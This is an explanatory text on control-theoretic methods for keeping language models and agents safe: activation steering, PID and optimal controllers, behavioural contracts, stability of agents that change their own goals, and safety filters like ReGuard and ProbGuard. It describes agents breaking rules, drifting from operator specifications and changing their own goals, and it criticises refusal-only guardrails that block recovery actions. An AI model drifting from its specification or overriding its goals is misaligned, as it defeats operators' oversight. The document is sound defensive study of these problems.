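Researchers find the direction for politeness by running the model on polite and toxic texts, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the toxic average from the polite one. If the polite average were (2, 5) and the toxic average (4, 1), the difference, called a steering vector, would be (−2, 4). Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes polite words more likely, although the software still draws each word at random.

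Adding a fixed vector uses no feedback, so the model receives the same push whether its text is hostile or already polite. Too strong a push damages the text.

### A controller with three terms

Suppose $y$ measures how far the model's behaviour is from a target of 0, $u$ is the correction, and

$$y_{\text{next}} = 0.8y + u + 0.2$$

Without correction, $y$ settles at 1, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. A proportional controller applies a correction in proportion to the current error. With a gain of 0.3, the correction is $u = -0.3y$, so the system becomes $y_{\text{next}} = 0.5y + 0.2$ and settles at 0.4. It can't settle at 0, because the correction there would be zero and the constant push of 0.2 would move $y$ away again. A higher gain leaves a smaller error, but at 1.8 or more the corrections overshoot so far that $y$ never settles, so the remaining error is always above 0.1.

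An integral term removes this error by adding up all past errors. If the controller also subtracts 0.1 times that sum, the correction keeps growing until the sum reaches 2, which cancels the push exactly:

| Step | Proportional only | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Long run | 0.40 | 0 |

By the time $y$ reaches the target, the sum is above 2, so $y$ overshoots before it settles. A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and weakens the correction as the error falls. This often reduces overshoot, but in this system a derivative gain of 0.2 increases the largest overshoot slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11. A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller, and engineers have to tune its gains for each system.

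### PID control inside a model

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply PID control from layer to layer. If $r_k$ is the difference between the average wanted and unwanted activations at layer $k$, the correction is

$$u_k = G_P\,r_k + G_I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + G_D\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

where $G_P$, $G_I$ and $G_D$ are the gains of the three terms. Nguyen and colleagues show that several earlier steering methods use only the first term, and so leave an error like the 0.4 above. They model the average error $e$ as

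$$e_{k+1} = A_k\,(e_k - u_k) + w_k$$

where $A_k$ describes how layer $k$ transforms small changes and $w_k$ is a disturbance. Let $M$ be the most that any layer can magnify a change, $q$ the most it can magnify the error left after the proportional correction, and $h$ the size of the integral gain. Their stability proof requires $q + Mh < 1$. If every layer multiplied the error by 0.8 and the proportional gain were 0.3, $q$ would be 0.56 and the integral gain would have to stay below 0.55.

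The integral term then cancels the part of the disturbance that corrections can affect. In the small system, this required a constant disturbance and more than eight steps. Llama3-8B has only 32 layers, and each transforms its input differently, so the disturbance may not stay constant for long enough. The proof also concerns an average over prompts, so errors on individual prompts could still be large.

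Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured how many answers were toxic with a classifier and, separately, with a language model. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and tested general knowledge with MMLU.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Proportional only | PID |
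|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic, by language model | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Gemma2-2B | Perplexity | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 |
| Gemma2-2B | MMLU score | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic, by classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic, by language model | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |
| Llama3-8B | Perplexity | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
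| Llama3-8B | MMLU score | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the proportional term. The other two terms reduce toxicity a little further, by about as much as the results vary between runs. With PID steering, perplexity rises by 9% for Gemma and 6% for Llama, so the models become somewhat less fluent. The measured remaining toxicity depends heavily on the judge. For Gemma, the language-model judge labels almost six times as many answers toxic as the classifier does.

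The name "feedback controller" also overstates what the method does. The correction vectors come from averages calculated before the model is used, so every prompt gets the same ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes the method as effectively open-loop.

### Correcting only when necessary

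Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, who later worked on the GenCtrl toolkit, distinguish steering, which pushes a model in a direction, from control, which guarantees that some quantity stays within limits. They train a linear probe for each layer, a formula that estimates a property such as toxicity from the activations. If $w$ contains the probe's weights and $b$ is the highest permitted score, the smallest correction that brings activations $x$ back within the limit is

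$$\theta = -\frac{w\cdot x - b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w \quad\text{if } w\cdot x > b, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

With weights (3, 4), a limit of 5 and activations (3, 1), the score is 13. The correction is (−0.96, −1.28), and the new activations, (2.04, −0.28), score exactly 5. Activations that already score 5 or less stay the same, which helps preserve the quality of the text.

This gives a bound on every run, because the corrected activations meet the limit whatever the prompt and sampled tokens. However, the bound applies to the probe's score, not the text. If the probe gives a threat a low score, the controller does not change the activations and the bound still holds. A guarantee about the text needs further assumptions, which Cheng and Amo Alonso describe as rigid. They tested the method on toxicity, sentiment and the choice between English and Spanish, and found that it steered all three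 while maintaining text quality.

### Planning the correction across layers

Making the smallest correction at each layer may not give the smallest total correction. Suppose the error is 1 and the next layer doubles it. Removing the error after that layer takes a correction of 2, while removing it before takes a correction of 1. If the total is the sum of the squared corrections, waiting gives 4 and acting early gives 1. The best plan applies 0.8 before the layer and 0.4 after it, for a total of 0.8.

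Skifstad and colleagues find such plans with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory that minimises

$$J = \sum_k \left(\delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k + u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\right)$$

Here $\delta z_k$ is the error at layer $k$ and $u_k$ the correction. Engineers choose $Q_k$ and $R_k$ to set how much errors and corrections cost. The method works backwards from the last layer to calculate a gain $K_k$ for each one. While the model writes, the correction is

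$$u_k = \left(\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k\right)K_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the steering direction, $v_k^\top z_k$ the current strength of the property and $\beta_k^*$ the wanted strength. This is true feedback, because the correction depends on the activations the model has just computed.

The calculation treats each layer as linear for small changes. Transformer layers aren't linear, but Skifstad and colleagues find that a layer's best linear approximation is similar for different prompts. They derive an upper bound on the gap between the wanted and actual strength, and this bound grows with the approximation error. Their planning doesn't account for the random choice of tokens, although the controller can calculate a new correction for every token. They report better control of toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and chosen concepts than earlier steering methods.

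All these methods need the property to correspond to a direction in the activations, which is not true of every model. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, applied the same regulator to models that control robots. They first checked whether a flat boundary could separate the activations for normal camera images from those for disturbed ones. It could for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but barely for LingBot-VA. Steering worked well on the first two models and badly on LingBot-VA.

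This check used only three dimensions, because a boundary in thousands of dimensions can separate almost any small set of examples. For the same reason, an engineer who trains a toxicity probe should test it on new texts before relying on it.

Activation steering can make forbidden outputs rarer, but even perfect control of the activations wouldn't rule them out, because sampling gives every token some chance of being chosen unless the software excludes it. The operator therefore still has to measure how often forbidden outputs occur. Customers of hosted models can't use activation steering, so they have to correct the agent from outside the model.

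### Contracts for a whole session

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes writing an agent's rules as a contract that a program checks at every step. For the purchasing agent, it might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Preconditions, which must hold at the start | The operator has set the day's budget |
| Hard rules, which must always hold | No payment above $500 |
| Soft rules, which may lapse briefly | Messages to suppliers stay professional |
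| Recovery, which repairs a soft lapse | Ask the agent to rewrite the message |

An agent $(p,\delta,k)$-satisfies its contract if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least $p$. It must keep every hard rule throughout the session, and whenever it breaks more than a share $\delta$ of the soft rules, it must return to that share or less within $k$ steps. For example, with ten soft rules, $p=0.99$, $\delta=0.1$ and $k=3$, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two or more, it must return to one or none within three steps. At least 99% of sessions must meet this soft-rule condition, and at least 99% must have no hard violation.

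Recovery makes the soft standard much easier to meet. If each step complies with probability $q$ and recovery repairs a share $r$ of lapses, the chance that it repairs every lapse over $T$ steps is at least

$$1 - T(1-q)(1-r)$$

With $q$ at 99% and $r$ at 95%, this comes to 95% for 100 steps, compared with 37% without recovery. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula gives only a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability is $(1-(1-q)(1-r))^T$, which still decays exponentially, though 20 times more slowly, and falls to 37% after 2,000 steps. Recovery applies only to soft rules, because it can't undo actions such as a forbidden payment.

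### The drift theorem

Drift is a gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from what its operator specified. Bhardwaj models it as

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $D$ is the amount of drift, $\alpha$ the rate at which it builds up, $\gamma$ the strength of recovery and $\sigma\,dW$ random noise. In the long run, the average drift is $\alpha/\gamma$ and its variance is $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, each step adds about 0.02 and recovery removes about a tenth of the existing drift. The two balance at 0.2, where a tenth of the drift is 0.02. The recovery term is a proportional controller, so it leaves a permanent error just as $u=-0.3y$ did.

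The mathematics is standard and correct, but applying it requires knowing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Bhardwaj emphasises the condition $\gamma > \alpha$, which only guarantees that the average drift score stays below 1. The score can't exceed 1 by definition, so an operator learns nothing useful from meeting this condition.

### What 1,980 sessions showed

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in four experiments with ten tasks in financial advice. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every answer against twelve rules.

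| Experiment | Models | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a contract, 6 turns | 7 | 420 |
| The same over 12 turns | 4 | 240 |
| With hostile or contradictory instructions | 4 | 720 |
| With parts of the contract removed | 4 | 600 |

In the first experiment, agents with a contract kept 97.3% of hard rules on average, compared with 96.1% without one. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. Mistral Large 3 improved from 83.8% to 88.2%, but still broke about four hard rules per session. The program recorded hard violations but did not block them.

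Agents with a contract broke more soft rules, however, at 6.15 per session compared with 0.10 for agents without one. Bhardwaj argues that the contract only revealed violations that nobody would otherwise have noticed, but also states that the same evaluator checked the same rules in both groups. Either the agents with contracts broke about 60 times as many soft rules, or the two groups were checked differently and the comparison is invalid.

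The experiments can't confirm the drift theorem either. Finding $\alpha$ requires measuring how fast drift builds up without a contract, but the paper doesn't report drift for those sessions. In the 12-turn sessions, the fitted curves explained between 49% and 75% of the variation and had the wrong shape. In the theorem's model, drift rises fastest at the start and then levels off, but GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth. The paper's headline limit of 0.27 is just above the highest value any language model reached in 12 turns (0.264), and nothing in the data suggests that drift would have stopped there.

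The best test of $\gamma$ was to remove the recovery mechanism, which should have increased drift. Each of the four models had the same average drift, to three decimal places, with recovery, without it, and even when the contract contained no rules. Separate random runs would hardly ever agree so closely. The 600 sessions also used about 5,200 tokens each, compared with 24,500 in the first experiment, although both had six turns. The experiment may have scored a single set of sessions five times. In any case, the results give no evidence that recovery reduces drift.

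### Does the drift score track harm?

The drift score is supposed to combine the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference. In the first experiment, however, every model's drift equals the average of the shares of hard and soft rules it broke, apart from rounding. GPT-5.2, for example, broke no hard rules and 16.9% of soft ones, and its drift was 0.084. The mix of actions therefore seems to have contributed nothing to the score.

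Such a score is a poor guide to harm. With twelve equally weighted rules, an unprofessional message and a leak of customer data each add about 0.083 to the score for the turn in which they happen. Giving serious rules more weight would help, but one disastrous violation would still barely change the average over a long session. The score also ignores anything the contract doesn't mention, and Bhardwaj warns that a contract with a few shallow rules can create a false sense of security.

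Even if the drift model were exactly right, limiting average drift would not cap the drift in any single run. Take $\alpha=0.02$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.02$, and suppose the operator wants drift to stay below 0.4, twice the average. At any one moment in the long run, the chance of exceeding 0.4 is about 4 in a million, but an agent that keeps running will exceed it after about 130,000 steps on average. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum, drift will eventually cross any fixed threshold with probability one, though stronger recovery delays the crossing.

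An operator can use the $(p,\delta,k)$ standard without the drift theorem by counting the sessions that fail it and calculating an upper limit, as for any other violation.

### When stable parts make an unstable whole

So far, the controller has stayed the same while the agent varied. Agents can also change their own strategy, tools or goals during a run, which creates a new problem. Suppose the purchasing agent has two strategies, and let $x$ be the shortage of supplies and $y$ the overspend, both in hundreds of dollars. Restocking halves the shortage, but its rush orders add twice the old shortage to the overspend. Saving halves the overspend, but its cancelled orders add twice the old overspend to the shortage:

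| Strategy | Next shortage | Next overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Restock | $0.5x$ | $2x + 0.5y$ |
| Save | $0.5x + 2y$ | $0.5y$ |

Either strategy is stable on its own, since the shortage and the overspend both shrink towards zero if the agent sticks with it. But switching at every step can make them grow. Suppose the agent starts with a shortage of $100. Restocking leaves a shortage of $50 and an overspend of $200. Saving then raises the shortage to $425, and after the agent restocks and saves once more, the shortage is about $1,900. If the agent keeps each strategy for at least five steps before switching, both problems shrink again.

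Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse this problem for AI agents that supervise physical systems. They distinguish five levels of agency:

1. The agent follows a fixed policy.
2. It adapts its own parameters and memory.
3. It chooses among tools or strategies.
4. It rearranges its workflow.
5. It changes its own goals.

Each level adds another way to destabilise the loop. They prove that the system is stable if

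$$g > L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}$$

The left side, $g$, is the rate at which errors shrink if the agent changes nothing. The terms on the right are the reductions in that rate from adapting at speed $\rho$, changing goals or designs at speed $\eta$, delays of up to $\bar\tau$, switching strategy every $\tau_\sigma$ seconds on average, and rearranging the workflow every $\tau_c$ seconds. $L_\theta$, $L_d$ and $\beta$ measure how sensitive the system is to each of the first three, and $\nu_\sigma$ and $\nu_c$ are upper bounds on how much a single strategy switch or workflow rearrangement can magnify the error. All these terms reduce the same margin, so an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often.

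In a simulation, Eslami and Yu let an agent switch between two controllers, each stable on its own. In one case it adapted slowly and kept each controller for 4 seconds. In the other it adapted quickly, switched every 0.4 seconds and had longer delays:

| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which errors shrink | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
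| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The first system settled and the second diverged. A negative margin doesn't prove that a system will diverge, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The constants are also hard to estimate for a language model, and the analysis assumes that the agent never misunderstands its instructions. A stable system can also pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent that replaces "stay within budget" with "never run out of paper" can settle into overspending every day.

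Even without knowing the constants, an operator can still limit how often an agent changes course. The operator can make the agent wait a minimum time between changes, or use hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for switching in each direction. For example, the purchasing agent might start saving when it has overspent by $200 and return to restocking only when the overspend has fallen below $50. In the architecture that Du and Chan recommend, the conventional controller keeps its settings until the next call to the language model. This ensures some time between changes, but the model's slow responses also reduce the stability margin.

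## Predicting dangerous actions and replacing them with safe ones

Feedback corrects a mistake after it has happened, which is too late if the mistake is a forbidden payment. A safety filter acts earlier. It checks each action the agent proposes before the action takes effect, and replaces any that would lead to a violation. It has three parts:

| Part | What it does | Example in a self-driving car |
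|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Predicts whether the system can stay safe after the proposed action | Calculates that driving straight on would leave too little room to turn |
| Fallback policy | Supplies a safe action | Steers around the obstacle |
| Switching rule | Chooses which action takes effect | Uses the fallback if the predicted margin is zero or less |

Most guardrails for language-model agents only monitor for danger, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*. When they detect it, they refuse the action and supply nothing in its place. That is usually harmless for a chatbot, but a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the guardrail only blocks steering commands. Similarly, suppose the purchasing agent has ordered the same printer from two suppliers by mistake and can cancel one order until 5 p.m. If a guardrail notices the duplicate and blocks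 everything the agent does next, the company pays for both printers.

A safety filter can give a safety guarantee that holds on every run, even if the agent is stochastic, because it checks the action the model has sampled. Suppose the fallback policy can keep the system safe from the starting state, and the monitor approves an action only if the fallback could still do so afterwards. The fallback can then keep the system safe after every approved action, and it takes over whenever the monitor rejects one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that this works with any fallback policy, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A weak fallback only makes the filter intervene more often.

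According to *Physical AI* (2026), in practice the filter also needs current information, feasible corrections, and enough time to switch. If two copies of the purchasing agent share a card, a monitor may check one payment against a balance that doesn't yet reflect the other. Both payments could pass the check and together exceed the limit.

### States with no way out

The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure. It can be much smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. To find it, Pandya and colleagues define a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance between state $s$ and failure, which is negative once the system has failed. The safety value is the smallest margin that occurs under the best possible policy $\pi$:

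$$V(s) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t\ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

A state is in the safe set if its value is zero or more.

One of their tests involves an online shopping cart. The agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains ten items that cost $30, $20, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8, $7, $6 and $5, and that only the total at checkout counts. If the agent starts by removing the cheapest items, the safety value falls with each removal:

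| Latest item removed | Removals left | Lowest total still possible | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $35 | $15 |
| $5 | 4 | $40 | $10 |
| $6 | 3 | $46 | $4 |
| $7 | 2 | $54 | −$4 |

The third removal lowers the total from $111 to $104, so a monitor that checks only one step ahead would approve it. But no choice of the last two removals could then meet the budget, so the filter has to reject the third removal and take out the $30 item instead.

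### Barrier functions

Calculating a safety value means looking at all possible futures, which is often too slow. A barrier function replaces this with a condition on one step. It is a score $h(x)$ that is zero or more in safe states, and each action must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_t)$$

for a fixed $a$ between 0 and 1. Each step can therefore use up at most a share $a$ of the remaining margin. After $t$ steps the margin is at least $(1-a)^t h(x_0)$, which never becomes negative.

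Suppose an agent tops up an advertising account from a $500 budget, where $h$ is the amount remaining and $a$ is 0.2. If the agent spends as much as it can at each step, its limit is $100 in the first step, $80 in the second and $64 in the third. If it proposes $150 at the start, the filter reduces this to $100. Du and Chan recommend such filters for commands from language models because they make the smallest change that keeps the system safe.

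The condition lets the margin shrink towards zero. In this example, the margin could be below $6 after 20 steps, so a small measurement error might hide a violation. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses a related function to keep a minimum distance from the limit. A barrier function also requires every safe state to have at least one action that satisfies the condition. The advertising agent can always spend nothing, but a fast car close to a wall may have no such action. Engineers have to choose $h$ so that the system never reaches such a state.

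### Limits on the chance of ever failing

If an action's result is random, a filter can't always predict which state comes next. Pandya and colleagues use the average safety value of the possible next states, but a positive average still permits failures. Suppose an action leads to a value of +3 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 2.6, so the filter approves the action, although it makes failure unavoidable 10% of the time. After 20 such actions, the chance of at least one failure is 88%.

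A supermartingale certificate limits that chance directly. It is a score $V(x)$, different from the safety value above, that is never negative and meets two conditions:

1. In every permitted state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.
2. In every unsafe state, the score is at least 1.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting score, $V(x_0)$. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) build on this standard result. The reasoning is the same as for the bets on an agent's violation rate.

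For example, suppose a risk level rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6 at each step. If it is $d$ below the limit, the score $(2/3)^d$ meets both conditions, because it equals 1 at the limit and its average after one step is unchanged:

$$0.4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d-1} + 0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d+1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d}$$

A system that starts 12 below the limit therefore has at most a $(2/3)^{12}$ chance, or about 0.8%, of ever reaching it, and in this case the bound is exact.

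The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the level really rises with probability 0.45, the chance of reaching the limit is about 9%, and at 0.5 it is 100%. The result also requires that the level can fall indefinitely. A count of unresolved complaints can't go below zero, so it would always stay within reach of the limit and eventually hit it. An operator could still cap the chance of that happening within a fixed number of steps.

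Abate and Ichtchenko note that a suitable score exists whenever the system really is that safe. They also construct certificates for more complicated rules, such as "if requests keep arriving, the agent keeps answering them". Finding the score is the hard part. It must meet the conditions in every state, and a neural network trained on examples may miss some. If the average score can rise by up to $\eta$ per step, the bound for $H$ steps weakens to

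$$V(x_0) + \eta H$$

With a starting score of 0.8% and an error of only 0.0001 per step, the bound for 1,000 steps is 10.8%. The transition probabilities also have to stay the same over time.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, apply the barrier idea to the probability of safety. Let $\Psi$ be the probability that a standard controller would keep the system safe for the next $T$ steps. With a target of 99% and $a=0.5$, the method allows a probability of 99.6% to fall to 99.3% on average in one step, but allows no average fall from exactly 99%. They prove that the average of $\Psi$ then never drops below the target. However, each period of $T$ steps can carry a 1% risk, so ten periods could carry up to 10%. The proof also assumes that the estimate of $\Psi$ is right. In their simulations of a car on slippery roads,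 a language model turned the user's instructions into a definition of the safe set, which could introduce further errors.

### Training a filter on consequences

Pandya and colleagues trained a filter called ReGuard, based on Llama-3.2-1B. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation and estimates the safety value of each possible action. After every simulated action, training adjusts the estimate towards

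$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If every action in $s'$ leads to a crash, the values there become negative, and the value of the action that led to $s'$ then falls as well. Repeating this carries the warning back to earlier decisions. For driving, they added a term for reaching the goal, so that the filter would learn to make progress as well as avoid obstacles. Training took 66 hours for driving, 150 for shopping and 80 for giving advice, each on one graphics card.

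In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the system being tested chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a "privileged" filter that receives exact positions instead of text, and with language models not trained for the task. They also trained two versions to choose good single actions, one using the privileged filter's choices and the other using a language model's evaluation of each action.

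| System in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on the privileged filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's opinions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

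Using text alone, ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the privileged filter, but it still failed in almost one run in five. The untrained models are now old, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so current models might do much better.

ReGuard's monitor often misses dangerous actions, which are what an operator most needs it to catch. It approved 99% of the actions that turned out to be safe, but rejected only 56% of those that led to failure. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates how often its fallback can recover. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 92% of the dangerous actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones. An operator could make ReGuard stricter by switching to the fallback at a threshold above zero, chosen using calibration runs.

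Next, they used one copy of ReGuard to protect three Llama models of different sizes while those models drove. It intervened only when its monitor predicted failure, and gave a higher success rate than every alternative for all three models. One alternative was LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, in a version retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. LlamaGuard didn't help the models reach the goal more often, and adding a fallback policy made little difference. It had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash in the next step, so it usually detected danger too late for the fallback to work.

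The shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget in seven, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B in five, and Llama-3.2-3B in four. With one failure in eight, ReGuard's true failure rate could be as high as 47% at 95% confidence. The task is also simple enough that a short program would meet the budget whenever possible by removing the five most expensive items.

In the last test, ReGuard advised a driver instead of steering. The driver was another language model. One version had no special instructions, and the other was told to follow advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise do the opposite. ReGuard was given the correct steering choice and had to phrase it persuasively. Pandya and colleagues first compared its advice at every step with that of the untrained Llama-3.2-1B. They then let ReGuard advise only when it predicted danger, and compared this with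 giving the driver no advice.

| Test | Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at every step | Ordinary | 82.4% | 84.9% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Advice at every step | Needs urgency | 42.9% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| Advice only in danger | Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Advice only in danger | Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

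ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other, even when it was supposed to advise only in danger. The remaining failures show how much weaker a filter is when it can only give advice.

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for ReGuard. Their method also needs a simulator that shows the real consequences of actions, which many office tasks lack, and each new rule requires new training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes the rule as text, to avoid this retraining. The filter reduced collisions in robot tasks, but collision rates remained high on two of the tasks when it had to find the obstacles in camera images.

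### Predicting violations from past runs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build a monitor from records of past runs. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The method has five steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
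2. The software counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities.
4. It calculates the chance of staying safe from each state.
5. During a new run, it intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

If past runs moved from state $i$ to state $j$ $n_{ij}$ times out of $n_i$, and $k_i$ next states are possible, the estimated probability is

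$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

The added 1 keeps the estimated probability of a possible event above zero even if the event hasn't happened yet. If a state occurred 20 times, had three possible next states and never led to a violation, the estimated chance of a violation is 1 in 23.

Suppose the purchasing agent's chain has three states:

| Current state | Next: normal | Next: near the limit | Next: over the limit |
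|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Near the limit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Over the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $r_N(h)$ and $r_L(h)$ be the chance of going over the limit within $h$ steps, starting from normal and from near the limit. Both are zero for $h=0$, and the rest follow one step at a time:

$$r_N(h) = 0.9\,r_N(h-1) + 0.1\,r_L(h-1)$$
$$r_L(h) = 0.6\,r_N(h-1) + 0.3\,r_L(h-1) + 0.1$$

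| Steps left | Risk from normal | Risk from near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 21.9% |

If the operator requires at least an 80% chance of staying safe, the monitor should intervene near the limit when ten steps remain, but not when three remain. If the run never ends, this chain eventually exceeds the limit with probability one, so the calculation needs a time limit or a "finished" state.

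Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. They built each chain from 30 runs. When set to warn if the chance of staying safe fell below 30%, ProbGuard gave a warning in every scenario and no false alarms in a separate set of safe runs. Depending on the scenario, the warning came an average of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios the average was less than a second, and the shortest warning was useless because ProbGuard needs about 0.1 seconds for each calculation.

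Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings but many more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

The second test used a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini. When ProbGuard predicted a violation, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's instructions:

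| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Warnings prevented 65% of the unsafe outcomes, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. But the agent can ignore a warning, so warnings are closer to feedback than to a safety filter, which would supply the safe action itself.

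Wang and Wei also prove that, with enough past runs, the estimated chance of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true chance with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, the household agent needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs per chain. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. An error of 0.1 is also large, since the true chance could be 85% when the estimate is 95%.

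Driving needs even more data because the car almost always stays in the same state from one step to the next, and the final outcome depends on very rare changes. If the estimated chances of a violation and of finishing safely are both 1 in 100,000 per step, the predicted chance that a run ends in a violation is one half. If the true chance of a violation is 2 in 100,000 per step, this rises to two thirds, even though the estimate was wrong by only 0.00001. Wang and Wei therefore suggest a simpler estimate for driving, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs but treats any change that never occurred in the data as impossible.

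The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to the future. In the purchasing example, "near the limit" might cover both an agent with no orders pending and one that is about to place a large order. The chain assigns both agents the same risk, and extra runs would not correct that. The operator would have to add pending orders to the state.

### Filtering text while the model writes it

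A barrier function can also filter a model's text one token at a time. Suppose a classifier gives the text so far a safety score of 0.5, and $a$ is 0.4, so the score after the next token must be at least 0.3. The filter scores the text that each candidate would produce:

| Candidate | Original probability | Score with this token | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
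| C | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The software then samples from the remaining tokens. The score can't become negative on any run, provided that at least one token always passes. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Miyaoka and Inoue built a barrier-function filter for Llama 3, with the older language model RoBERTa as the scorer, and report that it needed fewer interventions to meet the user's requirements. The filter works without retraining the main model. Their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), builds the filter around an existing evaluation model.

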